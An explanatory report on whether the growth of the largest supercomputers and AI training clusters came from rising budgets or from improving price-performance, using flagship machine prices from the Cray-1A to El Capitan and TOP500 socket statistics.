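# Spending versus price-performance as sources of growth in the largest computers

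## How budgets, chip prices and machine size combine into growth

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day at numerical calculation. Government laboratories have bought many of the largest ones for work such as simulating weather and nuclear weapons, and in the past decade or so AI companies have built similar clusters of processors to train their models. Both kinds of machine have become faster by many orders of magnitude. Some of that growth came from buyers spending more than earlier buyers had, and some came from manufacturers selling more computing per dollar. The two sources are easy to confuse because the newest machine is often also the most expensive.

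### Operations, speed and the TOP500

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. A gigaFLOP/s is a billion per second, and the prefixes tera-, peta- and exa- each multiply by a further thousand, so an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion per second. Researchers usually describe a supercomputer by its speed in FLOP/s and an AI training run by the total FLOP it uses.

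Peak performance is a machine's theoretical maximum speed. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the number of operations a chip can complete in each clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2, which runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and can complete four operations in each, for a peak of 6 gigaFLOP/s. The same document compares peak performance to a "speed of light" because the manufacturer guarantees that no program will exceed it.

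Real programs run slower, partly because processors wait for data, so a fair comparison needs a test that every machine can run. The usual one is LINPACK, which measures how long a machine takes to solve a large dense system of linear equations (one in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation). For n equations the standard method takes about ⅔n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. A system of 10,000 equations, which fits in about a gigabyte of memory, needs roughly 670 billion operations, so a machine that finishes in 200 seconds scores about 3.3 gigaFLOP/s. Owners may choose n, and the largest problem that fits in memory generally gives the best score. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude methods that need fewer operations, because the fixed formula would count operations the machine never performed. They also require 64-bit arithmetic,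 which keeps about 16 significant digits.

Twice a year since 1993, the TOP500 has ranked the 500 fastest computers whose owners submit a LINPACK score. According to Strohmaier, in *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers*, the list's length came from market surveys that had found between 500 and 1,000 major vector supercomputers (the custom-built machines that then dominated the field). Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) recall in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that the founders insisted on measured speeds to keep out "often outlandish" estimates for systems that did not work reliably or did not exist.

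The ranking of the fastest machines still depends on whether peak or measured performance is used. On the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), LineShine, in Shenzhen, ranks first with a LINPACK score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranks second with 1.809. But El Capitan has the higher peak in the June table from TOP500 (2026), at 2.821 exaFLOP/s compared with 2.736 for LineShine. Among the five leading systems in that table, the measured score ranges from 51% of peak for Aurora, in Illinois, to 82% for JUPITER Booster, in Germany. A growth rate calculated from one machine's peak to another's LINPACK score can therefore be off by a factor of nearly two.

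### Two identities

For a supercomputer, the relation between money and speed is simple:

machine speed = budget × price-performance

Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar, so a machine's speed is by definition its budget multiplied by its price-performance. A laboratory that spends $100 million at 10 gigaFLOP/s per dollar gets one exaFLOP/s. The budget is hard to establish because a published figure may cover only the processors, or may also include the building, the storage and years of development work. Each choice gives a different price-performance for the same machine. Strohmaier and colleagues report that readers ask for the TOP500 to include costs, among other details, and reply that collecting such data first requires a consistent definition, which is often hard to write.

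For AI the quantity of interest is usually training compute, the total number of operations that go into training the final version of a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes two ways to estimate it: count the operations from the model's design and its data, or work from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who wrote the guide, express the hardware method as a product of four factors:

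training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs, partly because of memory bottlenecks and network delays. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of one petaFLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

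The first two factors multiply to give the cluster's peak speed, which is again budget times price-performance. So training compute also grows with spending and price-performance, as well as with software efficiency and running time, which do not affect a LINPACK score in the same way. Running time is hard to classify. A company that rents chips by the hour pays twice as much to double the length of a run, while one that owns its cluster can do so without buying another chip, although it gives up whatever else the chips could have done.

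FLOP/s figures also depend on the length of the numbers being processed. LINPACK requires 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly train with shorter ones, which chips process faster. On a benchmark that permits mixed precision, TOP500 lists LineShine at 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its LINPACK score, even though LineShine has none of the accelerator chips that gain most from shorter numbers. An AI cluster's advertised speed and a supercomputer's LINPACK score are therefore effectively in different units, and only their growth rates can be compared. Even the growth rates need care, because developers typically trained in 32-bit numbers before 2019, and the later move to 16 bits raised the recorded peak speed per chip by more than the chips' 32-bit arithmetic had improved.

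### Dividing growth into shares

A machine's speed is its budget multiplied by price-performance, so the growth factor of speed is the product of the other two growth factors. If budgets double every year and price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4, speed grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year.

How much of that did spending supply? Percentages give no clean answer. The budget rose by 100% and price-performance by 40%, which add up to 140%, but speed rose by 180%. The missing 40 points come from the extra dollars also buying at the better price, and they belong to neither factor alone. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition: log 2.8 = log 2 + log 1.4, with nothing left over. The growth share of a factor is therefore

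growth share = log(growth of the factor) ÷ log(growth of the total)

| | Yearly growth | Natural logarithm | Growth share | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 2.0× | 0.69 | 67% | 1,024× |
| Price-performance | 1.4× | 0.34 | 33% | 29× |
| Machine speed | 2.8× | 1.03 | 100% | about 29,600× |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, spending supplies about 67% of the growth. Speed doubles about one and a half times a year, and spending accounts for one of those doublings. The share is the same for any base of logarithm and, if the yearly rates hold steady, for any length of time. Spending mattered twice as much as price-performance on this scale, although its raw ten-year factor is 35 times as large (1,024 against 29).

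The share of growth that comes from spending also determines how much growth slows if spending levels off. When speed grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, a tenfold increase takes about 2.2 years. With a constant budget, speed grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, and the same increase takes nearly seven years.

Epoch AI applies this formula to AI training compute, dividing its growth among the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. It leaves out utilisation because it found only a weak upward trend in a small set of models. None of the three factors is money, and many mistakes occur in converting chips to dollars.

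### More processors and more money

The number of processors a buyer can afford is the budget divided by the price of each one, so a machine with twice as many processors does not necessarily cost twice as much. A laboratory with $50 million to spend on processors can buy 5,000 at $10,000 each. If the price of a processor of the same speed falls to $5,000, the laboratory can buy 10,000, and its machine is twice as fast. All of the growth comes from using more processors, with no increase in the budget.

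Processor counts can also understate how much spending contributed to growth. Suppose a new processor is eight times as fast as the old one and costs four times as much, and the laboratory buys the same number as before. The processor count has contributed nothing, but the budget has quadrupled while price-performance has only doubled, so spending supplied two-thirds of the growth (log 4 ÷ log 8).

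Strohmaier and colleagues counted the processor sockets in new TOP500 systems, with each socket representing one processor package. They attributed both the unusually fast growth before 2008 and most of the slowdown afterwards to changes in that count. Their finding concerns the size of machines, and prices are needed to determine whether owners also changed what they spent. Sockets are a better measure of size than cores, the separate processing units inside a package. LineShine, for example, has 13.8 million cores but only 45,360 packages, because each processor has 304 cores.

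### Why a dollar bought more computing

For most of the period since the 1960s, price-performance rose largely because manufacturers made transistors smaller. Two regularities describe the effect, and the older is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but past some point defects ruin too many chips, so at any date some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years. In 1975, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts, Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every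 two years. The law is usually stated in terms of transistor density, and for decades cost fell as density rose. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the fall in cost per transistor at 20–30% a year. That link has since weakened or broken. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google in which the cost per transistor has stayed flat since the chip generation of 2012, and Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, finds that the cost of a given area of silicon now rises faster than density does.

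Writers on supercomputing often use "Moore's law" differently, to mean a doubling of computing capability every 18 months. That is growth of 1.59 times a year, the rate Strohmaier and colleagues compare with the TOP500, whereas doubling every two years is growth of 1.41 times a year. Over a decade, the first rate gives a factor of about 100 and the second a factor of 32, so whether supercomputers "beat Moore's law" depends a good deal on which version the writer means.

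The second regularity, Dennard scaling, concerns speed and heat. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and lowering its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 1.4, typical of one chip generation, each circuit switches 1.4 times as fast, takes half the area and uses half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many of these faster circuits and run no hotter. This lasted until about the mid-2000s. As the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains, it ended because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Leakage was negligible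 when that voltage was around 800 millivolts, its historical level, but after decades of reductions it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, and designers could no longer lower voltages at the old pace. Heat then limited clock speeds, and manufacturers turned to putting several slower cores on each chip.

Lower prices may also affect budgets. Hutcheson reads Moore's law as an economic claim that cheaper chips would create new demand. On that reading, some spending happens only because price-performance improved. A spending share of 67% means that rising budgets accounted for two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't show how much owners would have spent if chips had stayed expensive.

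How much of the growth in the largest computers came from budgets, and how much from price-performance? How fast can AI training compute grow once budgets stop rising? The most direct evidence on the past is what buyers paid for flagship supercomputers from the Cray-1 of 1976 onwards. TOP500 statistics cover far more machines but omit prices. The switch from custom vector processors to mass-market ones is a case where the technology itself changed, and tests on real applications can be used to check whether LINPACK speed was useful in practice. For AI, the evidence is datasets of training runs, chip prices, and the accounts of the governments and companies that pay. For the future, there are only explicit projections and comparisons with other expensive scientific projects.

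## What flagship supercomputers have cost since the Cray-1

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a US laboratory for weather and climate science, received a Cray-1A in July 1977 as Cray Research's first official customer. The machine could perform at most 160 million operations per second (160 megaFLOP/s). NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* puts the price at $8.86 million, including nearly $1 million for disks. El Capitan, which reached the top of the TOP500 in 2024, cost about $600 million, or 68 times as much. US consumer prices rose about fivefold over that period, so the increase after inflation was about 13-fold. Peak speed rose by a factor of nearly 18 billion.

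On those figures, higher spending accounts for only about a tenth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The prices are the least certain part, because hardly any later machine has a price as clear as that of NCAR's Cray-1.

### Prices from buyers and the press

NCAR also itemised the cost of its next flagship, a four-processor Cray X-MP/48 that arrived in 1986. According to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*, the computer cost $14.6 million, a one-gigabyte solid-state disk $3.5 million and ordinary disks $2 million. The total was $20.1 million for a peak of 941 megaFLOP/s.

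The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, paid for most of the later American machines. ASCI Red, the first computer to pass one teraFLOP/s, cost $55 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. Published prices differ for Roadrunner, the first to pass one petaFLOP/s. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* puts all phases of the project at about $120 million, eWeek's *IBM Aims for a Petaflop* gives $100 million, and Jackson and Jackson's *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (2008) gives around $130 million. The laboratory's figure is the best of these because it comes from the buyer and covers the whole project.

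Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, never had a single purchase price. HPCwire's *ORNL Makes a Peta Commitment to Cray* (2006) reports a $200 million contract with Cray that included an unspecified amount for upgrading an older machine. Cray would not disclose the price of the new petascale system alone. The $200 million is probably best compared with the combined peak performance of the old and new parts, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Oak Ridge supercomputer is the world's fastest for science* (2008) gives as 1.64 petaFLOP/s.

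Japan's government has published fuller accounts. JAMSTEC's *地球シミュレータ開発史*, a history of the Earth Simulator by the marine research agency that ran it, divides the ¥56.3 billion total into ¥42.8 billion for the computer, ¥4.1 billion for peripherals and ¥9.5 billion for buildings and land. For the K computer, which led the TOP500 in 2011, the Cabinet Office lists ¥79.3 billion for the machine, ¥19.3 billion for its building and ¥12.6 billion for application software. For Fugaku, K's successor, the Cabinet Office's evaluation gives only a project total of ¥107.8 billion.

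Prices for the newest American machines come from The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-performance computing. Its early 2018 compilation, *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too*, puts Summit, at Oak Ridge, at around $1,000 per teraFLOP/s, or about $207 million for its peak of 207 petaFLOP/s. A late 2025 compilation, *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, reports that the Department of Energy spent 20% more than the original budgets on Frontier and El Capitan. If those budgets were $500 million each, the middle of the range in the department's 2018 request for proposals, the machines cost about $600 million apiece.

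| Machine | Year | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Price then | Price in 2018 dollars | 2018 dollars per teraFLOP/s | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | 1977 | 160 mega | $8.86m | $37m | 229 billion | Machine and disks |
| Cray X-MP/48 | 1986 | 941 mega | $20.1m | $46m | 49 billion | Machine, solid-state storage and disks |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.83 tera | $55m | $86m | 47 million | Not itemised |
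| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 41 tera | ¥46.9bn ($375m) | $523m | 12.8 million | Machine and peripherals, with design |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.38 peta | $120m | $140m | 102,000 | All phases of the project |
| Jaguar | 2008 | 1.64 peta | $200m | $233m | 142,000 | New machine and upgrade of the old one |
| K computer | 2011 | 11.3 peta | ¥79.3bn ($990m) | $1,110m | 98,000 | Machine, with design and prototypes |
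| Summit | 2018 | 207 peta | $207m | $207m | 1,000 | Estimated share of a joint contract |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 537 peta | ¥107.8bn ($1,010m) | $980m | 1,800 | Whole development project |
| Frontier | 2022 | 2.06 exa | $600m | $515m | 250 | Estimate from original budget |
| Aurora | 2023 | 1.98 exa | $500m or $200m | $412m or $165m | 208 or 83 | Contract before or after a write-off |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 2.82 exa | $600m | $480m | 170 | Estimate from original budget |

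The constant prices use the US consumer price index, and the yen figures use the average exchange rate for the year shown. Peak speed is the only measure available for the whole period, because the two Crays predate the TOP500. The current peaks of Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and Fugaku come from TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Roadrunner and K had LINPACK scores of 74.5% and 93% of peak, so the table calculates their peaks by dividing each score by its percentage.

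### Budgets supplied about a tenth of the growth

When The Next Platform made its 2018 compilation, Frontier and El Capitan existed only as a request for proposals. The Department of Energy wanted machines of about 1.3 exaFLOP/s and expected to pay $400–600 million for each. Taking $500 million as the price, The Next Platform calculated that each would cost 13.6 times as much as a Cray-1A in real terms and run 8.125 billion times as fast. Over the 45 years from 1977 to 2022, that gives

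yearly growth in price = 13.6^(1/45) ≈ 1.06

yearly growth in speed = (8.125 billion)^(1/45) ≈ 1.66

spending's growth share = log 13.6 ÷ log 8.125 billion = 1.13 ÷ 9.91 ≈ 11%

The real price of a flagship rose about 6% a year, while its speed rose about 66% a year. Spending therefore accounted for 11% of the growth in speed, and price-performance for the other 89%. El Capitan turned out more than twice as fast as planned and cost more in nominal dollars, but spending's share is still 11% when calculated from the resulting 13-fold rise in real price and 18-billion-fold rise in speed. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 1.3 billion times as much peak speed in 2024 as in 1977.

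Errors in the prices have little effect on spending's share of the growth, because speed has grown so much. Doubling the price of El Capitan, or halving that of the Cray-1A, adds only about three percentage points. Leaving out the adjustment for inflation raises the share to 18%. For spending to have supplied half of the growth, the real price would have had to rise about 130,000-fold, to nearly $5 trillion for El Capitan.

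According to NCAR, its computing performance improved about 430-fold between 1963, when it installed its first computer, a CDC 3600, and 1986, when the X-MP arrived, while the cost of a new supercomputer rose about sixfold. Consumer prices rose about 3.6-fold over those years. If NCAR's cost figure is not adjusted for inflation, which seems likely, the real price rose only about 1.7-fold and spending accounted for around 9% of the growth in performance. If the figure is already adjusted, the share would be 30%.

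Japan's flagships allow another check that needs no exchange rate. From the Earth Simulator to Fugaku, the total project budget rose from ¥56.3 billion to ¥107.8 billion, and peak speed rose about 13,000-fold. Japanese consumer prices barely moved between 2002 and 2020, so the yen figures need little adjustment. Spending accounts for about 7% of the growth, and the whole increase in spending came between the Earth Simulator and K. Fugaku's budget was slightly below K's total of ¥111.1 billion, and its peak speed was 48 times as high. The next machine, FugakuNEXT, has a development budget of just over ¥110 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPUs and Fujitsu Arm CPUs will power Japan's next $750M zetta-scale*, so Japan has planned three successive flagships at roughly the same nominal cost.

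### The price rose in steps

Costs grew by an average of 6% a year, but unevenly. In 2018 The Next Platform complained that even $400 million was a lot for a machine of this class "when $100 million used to do it" and $200 million had since become normal. American prices roughly fit that description. ASCI Red and Roadrunner cost $86 million and $140 million in 2018 dollars, and Sandia National Laboratories announced a $90 million contract for Red Storm, which came between them. Jaguar and Summit cost a little over $200 million each. The exascale machines, apart from Aurora, cost around $500 million. These price levels overlap in time, since Roadrunner and Jaguar date from the same year.

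Dividing the period at the American machines with the clearest prices shows when spending mattered most:

| From | To | Years | Growth in real price | Growth in peak speed | Spending's share | Yearly growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | ASCI Red | 20 | 2.3× | 11,400× | 9% | 1.53× |
| ASCI Red | Roadrunner | 11 | 1.6× | 750× | 7% | 1.75× |
| Roadrunner | Summit | 10 | 1.5× | 150× | 8% | 1.59× |
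| Summit | El Capitan | 6 | 2.3× | 14× | 32% | 1.34× |

For four decades, higher spending accounted for less than a tenth of the growth in each step, but between Summit and El Capitan it accounted for about a third. The real price more than doubled in those six years, whereas it had taken two decades to do so after the Cray-1A. Price-performance also improved more slowly than in any earlier step. If the Department of Energy had spent the same on El Capitan as on Summit in real terms, at El Capitan's price-performance, it would have got a machine of about 1.2 exaFLOP/s instead of 2.8.

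The last row is less reliable than the others because Summit's price is an estimate and, over only six years, one unusually cheap or expensive machine could change the result. If we start from Jaguar instead, the price doubled in 16 years while speed rose 1,700-fold, and spending's share is again 10%. A slowdown in price-performance growth after 2018 is plausible, but two machines are too few to establish its size.

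In 2018, The Next Platform attributed the higher cost of flagship machines to the end of Dennard scaling and the slowing of Moore's law. Designers could still make machines much faster by adding chips and changing the architecture, but each dollar bought less improvement than before. The publication also cited a more temporary factor, the rise in memory, flash storage and graphics processor prices since the government fixed Summit's budget four years earlier. The vendors could not pass that increase on. Summit cost about 30% less per teraFLOP/s than its original specification implied. The Next Platform judged that a buyer who signed a contract for the same machine in 2018 would have paid a lot more, so part of the apparent jump to the exascale budgets may be due to Summit's budget having been fixed before component prices rose.

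The Next Platform argues that by 2025 demand from AI companies had also made graphics processors much more expensive than they might otherwise have been. It guesses that two planned Department of Energy machines, Solstice and Discovery, will cost billions of dollars each. These figures don't belong in the price series, because they are guesses and the department may partly rent the machines.

The three Japanese machines cost far more per peak teraFLOP/s than American flagships of the same years would have: about 4.4 times as much for the Earth Simulator, 3.9 times for K and 3.3 times for Fugaku, based on interpolation between the American machines in the second table. A reader's comment beneath the 2025 article gives two reasons. First, the Earth Simulator could move far more data between memory and processor than its contemporaries, which added to its cost but not to its peak speed. Second,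 all three projects tried to deliver a computer several years before the industry would otherwise have produced one, so they paid for development that later buyers got more cheaply. Part of the Japanese premium therefore bought things that FLOP/s do not measure. For that reason alone, a series that switched between American and Japanese machines would show price-performance rising and falling sharply.

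### What a contract price includes

The Next Platform describes the pricing data in its 2018 compilation as vague. The budgets for big contracts also cover software development, external storage and services. Some contracts pay for an upgrade, and others for an initial system and a later upgrade. Where one contract bought two machines, as with Summit and Sierra, the publication split the money using its own judgment.

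These choices can change a price by a factor of two. Horizon, under construction for the Texas Advanced Computing Center, has a budget of $457 million, which also helps pay for converting a data centre and for space, power and cooling. The Next Platform estimates that only about $200 million of it is for the computer. K costs 40% more per teraFLOP/s if the price includes the building and the application software. Even the ¥79.3 billion for the machine alone covers more than building it. The original design had a second section with vector processors, which NEC was to make before it withdrew. About ¥8.5 billion for that section remained in the plan after the government had cancelled its manufacture, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's history of the budget, *スーパーコンピュータ「京」開発・整備に係る経費の推移について*.

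Upgrades distort price-performance more than total price. Sandia's Red Storm cost $90 million under its original contract and had a peak of 41.5 teraFLOP/s, or about $2.2 million per teraFLOP/s. In 2006, as the *Red Storm Case Study* recounts, the laboratory spent another $15 million and raised the peak to 124.4 teraFLOP/s. The added speed cost only about $180,000 per teraFLOP/s, a twelfth of the original rate, because the laboratory kept most of the machine it had already bought. Dividing the combined spending by the final peak gives about $840,000 per teraFLOP/s. Counting only the upgrade would lower that figure to $121,000, and counting only the original contract would lower it to about $720,000. Jaguar also grew through upgrades. It began in 2005 as a 25-teraFLOP/s machine and was upgraded several times before reaching the top of the ranking, as TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2009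 to June 2010* describes.

Exchange rates also distort the cost of Japanese machines in dollars. Dice Insights' *Japan Planning Exascale Computer for 2020* (2013) converts K's ¥110 billion to $1.08 billion, but at the average rate for 2011, when K first led the ranking, that was nearly $1.4 billion. Tom's Hardware converts FugakuNEXT's ¥110 billion to about $740 million. At the 2011 rate for K, Japan's flagship spending in dollars appears to fall by almost half between the two machines, although the budget in yen is the same.

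The price may also be less than the machine cost to make. The Next Platform describes flagship supercomputers as "breakeven at best and loss leaders in many cases", and no ordinary company would get such terms. Manufacturers accept them because the project also serves as research and development for products they will sell later. Equally deep discounts in every decade would not affect the growth rates, but there is no reason to expect that, and the discounts cannot be determined from the published prices.

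### Aurora and Blue Waters

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, shows how much a supercomputer's price and cost can differ. Intel was originally due to deliver a 180 petaFLOP/s machine in 2018. The laboratory and Intel revised the contract to call for one exaFLOP/s in 2021, and the computer arrived in 2023 with a peak of nearly two exaFLOP/s. Because of the delays, Intel took a $300 million write-off on the $500 million contract. The Next Platform subtracts the write-off from the contract price and treats Aurora as a $200 million machine, which makes it the cheapest on its list per teraFLOP/s, at around $100 before adjusting for inflation.

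Subtracting Intel's $300 million write-off from Aurora's $500 million price is questionable, because a loss in the seller's accounts does not by itself establish that the buyer paid less. If the Department of Energy paid the full $500 million, Aurora cost about $208 per teraFLOP/s in 2018 dollars, which is between Frontier and El Capitan. If it paid $200 million, the figure is $83, but that low price would reflect Intel's loss on a late machine, not an advance in what a dollar of manufacturing could produce. Aurora is therefore a poor endpoint for measuring price-performance. With a $200 million Aurora as the endpoint, the real price of a flagship fell by a fifth in the five years after Summit while its speed rose nearly tenfold, so spending would appear to have made a negative contribution to growth.

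IBM refused to take a loss on Blue Waters. It was to build the machine for the University of Illinois from its Power 775 servers, but withdrew because, according to The Next Platform, the machine was going to cost $1.5 billion. Cray then supplied a different machine under the same name for $188 million. The eightfold gap is probably exaggerated. According to the 2018 compilation, its figure for the IBM system was the list price of a fully loaded cluster, which a national laboratory would not normally pay.

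The 2025 article misprints Cray's $188 million as "$188 billion". It also credits Roadrunner with breaking the teraflops barrier, which ASCI Red had done more than a decade earlier, and says that reaching one teraFLOP/s would take 6.25 million Cray-1As, when the right number is 6,250. It labels the prices of its older machines "2023 dollars", but the Cray-1A's $36.8 million is NCAR's $8.86 million converted to 2018 dollars. In 2023 dollars it would be about $44.5 million. Comparing a new machine's current price with the older figures therefore overstates the real increase by about a fifth, although this changes spending's share of the growth by less than one percentage point. The article's $72 million for ASCI Red also looks low. Adjusted for inflation, it matches the $46 million agreement that Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported before construction,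 rather than the $55 million that Sandia gave for the finished machine.

IBM's withdrawal from Blue Waters points to a bias that correcting individual prices cannot remove, because the record includes a machine only if a government and a manufacturer agree on its price. Agencies usually set the budget first, as the Department of Energy did for Summit, and manufacturers then compete to offer the most speed within it. The slow rise in flagship prices therefore mainly reflects what governments were willing to spend, and it excludes designs that would have needed far more money, such as IBM's for Blue Waters.

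## What TOP500 statistics show about growth before and after 2008

Usable prices exist for only about a dozen flagship machines, and public institutions paid for all of them. The TOP500 has no prices, but it covers far more machines, including those of companies and universities. It also lists each machine's number of processors and LINPACK speed, which are enough to separate growth due to more processors from growth due to faster ones.

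The TOP500's editors have always ranked machines in the same way. In *A Chat with TOP500 Co-Author Horst Simon*, Sieslack reports that Simon, one of the editors, considers this the list's greatest value because it makes machines comparable across a millionfold range of speeds. According to Strohmaier and colleagues, about 190 of the 500 machines dropped off the list with each new edition until 2012. The new entries therefore provided a large sample of recent purchases.

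### Sockets and speed per socket

Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the speeds of the first- and last-ranked systems and to the average speed of all 500. Until 2008 these speeds grew by a factor of about 1.91 a year. Moore's law, which they take to mean a doubling every 18 months, gives 1.59, so the list outpaced it by a factor of 1.91 ÷ 1.59 = 1.20 a year. They suspected that buyers were putting more and more processors into each machine.

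Processor counts are only comparable if the processors are alike, so the researchers kept only the systems that were new to each list and excluded any with vector processors, accelerators such as graphics processors, or SIMD processors (arrays of simple units that all carry out the same instruction). In the remaining systems, the average number of sockets grew by a factor of 1.29 a year up to 2008, more than enough to account for the excess of 1.20. LINPACK speed per socket grew by a factor of 1.45 a year.

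The two rates multiply:

growth in speed = growth in sockets × growth in speed per socket

After 2008, growth in the number of sockets slowed to a factor of 1.07 a year, while speed per socket kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year until the data end in 2014. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.55, the same as the annual growth factor of the last-ranked system after 2008.

| | Up to 2008 | After 2008 |
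|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in sockets per system | 1.29× | 1.07× |
| Yearly growth in speed per socket | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Product of the two | 1.87× | 1.55× |
| Observed yearly growth in speed | 1.91× | 1.55× |
| Sockets' share of the product | 41% | 15% |
| Observed growth continued for 11 years | about 1,200× | about 120× |

On a logarithmic scale, the drop in socket growth accounts for about 90% of the slowdown. Strohmaier and colleagues put growth over 11 years at roughly 1,000-fold before 2008 and 100-fold afterwards.

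Speed per socket kept rising after clock speeds stalled because manufacturers fitted more cores into each package. It grew by a factor of 1.45 a year, a little slower than the 18-month version of Moore's law and a little faster than the two-year version.

The exact match at 1.55 somewhat overstates the agreement, because the observed rate describes the last-ranked system, whatever its design, while the two components describe new systems without accelerators. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, point out that the 2015 study covered only machines with one kind of processor and came before graphics processors were common in supercomputers. Leaving out accelerators could also have exaggerated the drop in socket growth. If the buyers of the biggest machines were the most likely to adopt accelerators, their machines would have dropped out of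 the sample after 2008, lowering the average socket count. That can't be the whole explanation, because growth also slowed for the last-ranked system, which is counted whatever its design.

The calculation would be hard to repeat today because a sample without accelerated systems would miss most of the computing power on the list. In June 2026, 277 of the 500 systems used accelerators, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* calculates that systems with accelerators already had 86% of the list's combined peak speed in November 2025.

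### How much the extra sockets cost

Whether the extra sockets required larger budgets depends on what each one cost, including its share of the memory and network. Flagship prices give a rough comparison. They rose by about 6% a year in real terms over the long run, and by about 4.5% a year between ASCI Red and Roadrunner, the period that overlaps best with the socket data. That is a 1.6-fold rise in 11 years. If the number of sockets had grown 1.29-fold a year, it would have increased about 16-fold over the same period.

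If the budgets of ordinary buyers grew at the long-run flagship rate of 6% a year, the cost per socket must have fallen by about 18% a year (1.06 ÷ 1.29 = 0.82). On a logarithmic scale, budgets would then explain 23% of the growth in sockets, and cheaper parts the other 77%. Budgets would account for about 9% of the total growth in speed. This is close to the one-tenth share calculated from flagship prices, but it is not independent confirmation, because the 6% comes from the same prices.

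The two samples are quite different. The flagships are a few exceptional machines, including the two Crays and Roadrunner, which the socket count would have excluded because they used vector processors or accelerators. The average new entrant on the TOP500 was much smaller, and its budget may have grown faster than a flagship's. Budgets would have had to rise by about 14% a year in real terms, or nearly sevenfold between 1993 and 2008, to explain half of the growth in sockets, and 46-fold to explain all of it. Even a 46-fold rise would explain only about 40% of the growth in speed, unless each socket also became more expensive. Falling prices for parts therefore probably explain most of the increase in processors, but the exact share can't be established without the prices of ordinary systems.

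### Why growth slowed

Growth slowed at the bottom of the list five years before it slowed in the total. According to The Next Platform's account of a June 2019 talk by Strohmaier, the last-ranked system first fell slightly short of its long-standing trend in June 2008. The combined speed of all 500 systems stayed on trend until June 2013, and then its growth slowed in the same way. Simon told Sieslack that the data had convinced him in 2012 that growth was slowing.

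The recession that began in 2007 probably does not explain the slowdown, although an early suggestion was that it had cut government and corporate budgets. The effect would have been temporary, but growth did not recover when the economy did. A general cut in budgets would probably also have slowed growth in the list's combined speed immediately.

In 2019, Strohmaier attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, after which buyers got more cores instead of faster ones. Doubling the cores helps most programs less than doubling the clock speed. Many machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which Strohmaier considered the buyers most sensitive to price-performance. If a new system offered too little improvement, they kept the old one or bought a smaller machine than they otherwise would have.

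The end of Dennard scaling could explain why buyers did not add more sockets, even though the 2015 analysis found no slowdown in speed per socket. LINPACK is unusually good at keeping many cores busy, so a company could have seen much smaller gains on its own software than the growth of 1.45 a year suggests. The price of a socket may also have stopped falling as processors grew larger and hotter, which the TOP500 data would not reveal. Either problem could have given buyers a reason to change their orders, so the weakness of the technology would appear in the socket count rather than in speed per socket.

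Government centres reacted differently, according to Strohmaier. Their yearly budgets are fairly stable, and when a new machine would not have brought the usual improvement, they saved for another year or two and bought a larger one. A centre that sets aside $20 million a year can spend $80 million on a machine every four years. If it waits six years, it can spend $120 million and buy a machine 50% larger with the same yearly budget. This gain occurs only once, so to maintain the old growth rate by saving alone, the centre would have to wait longer before each purchase than before the last.

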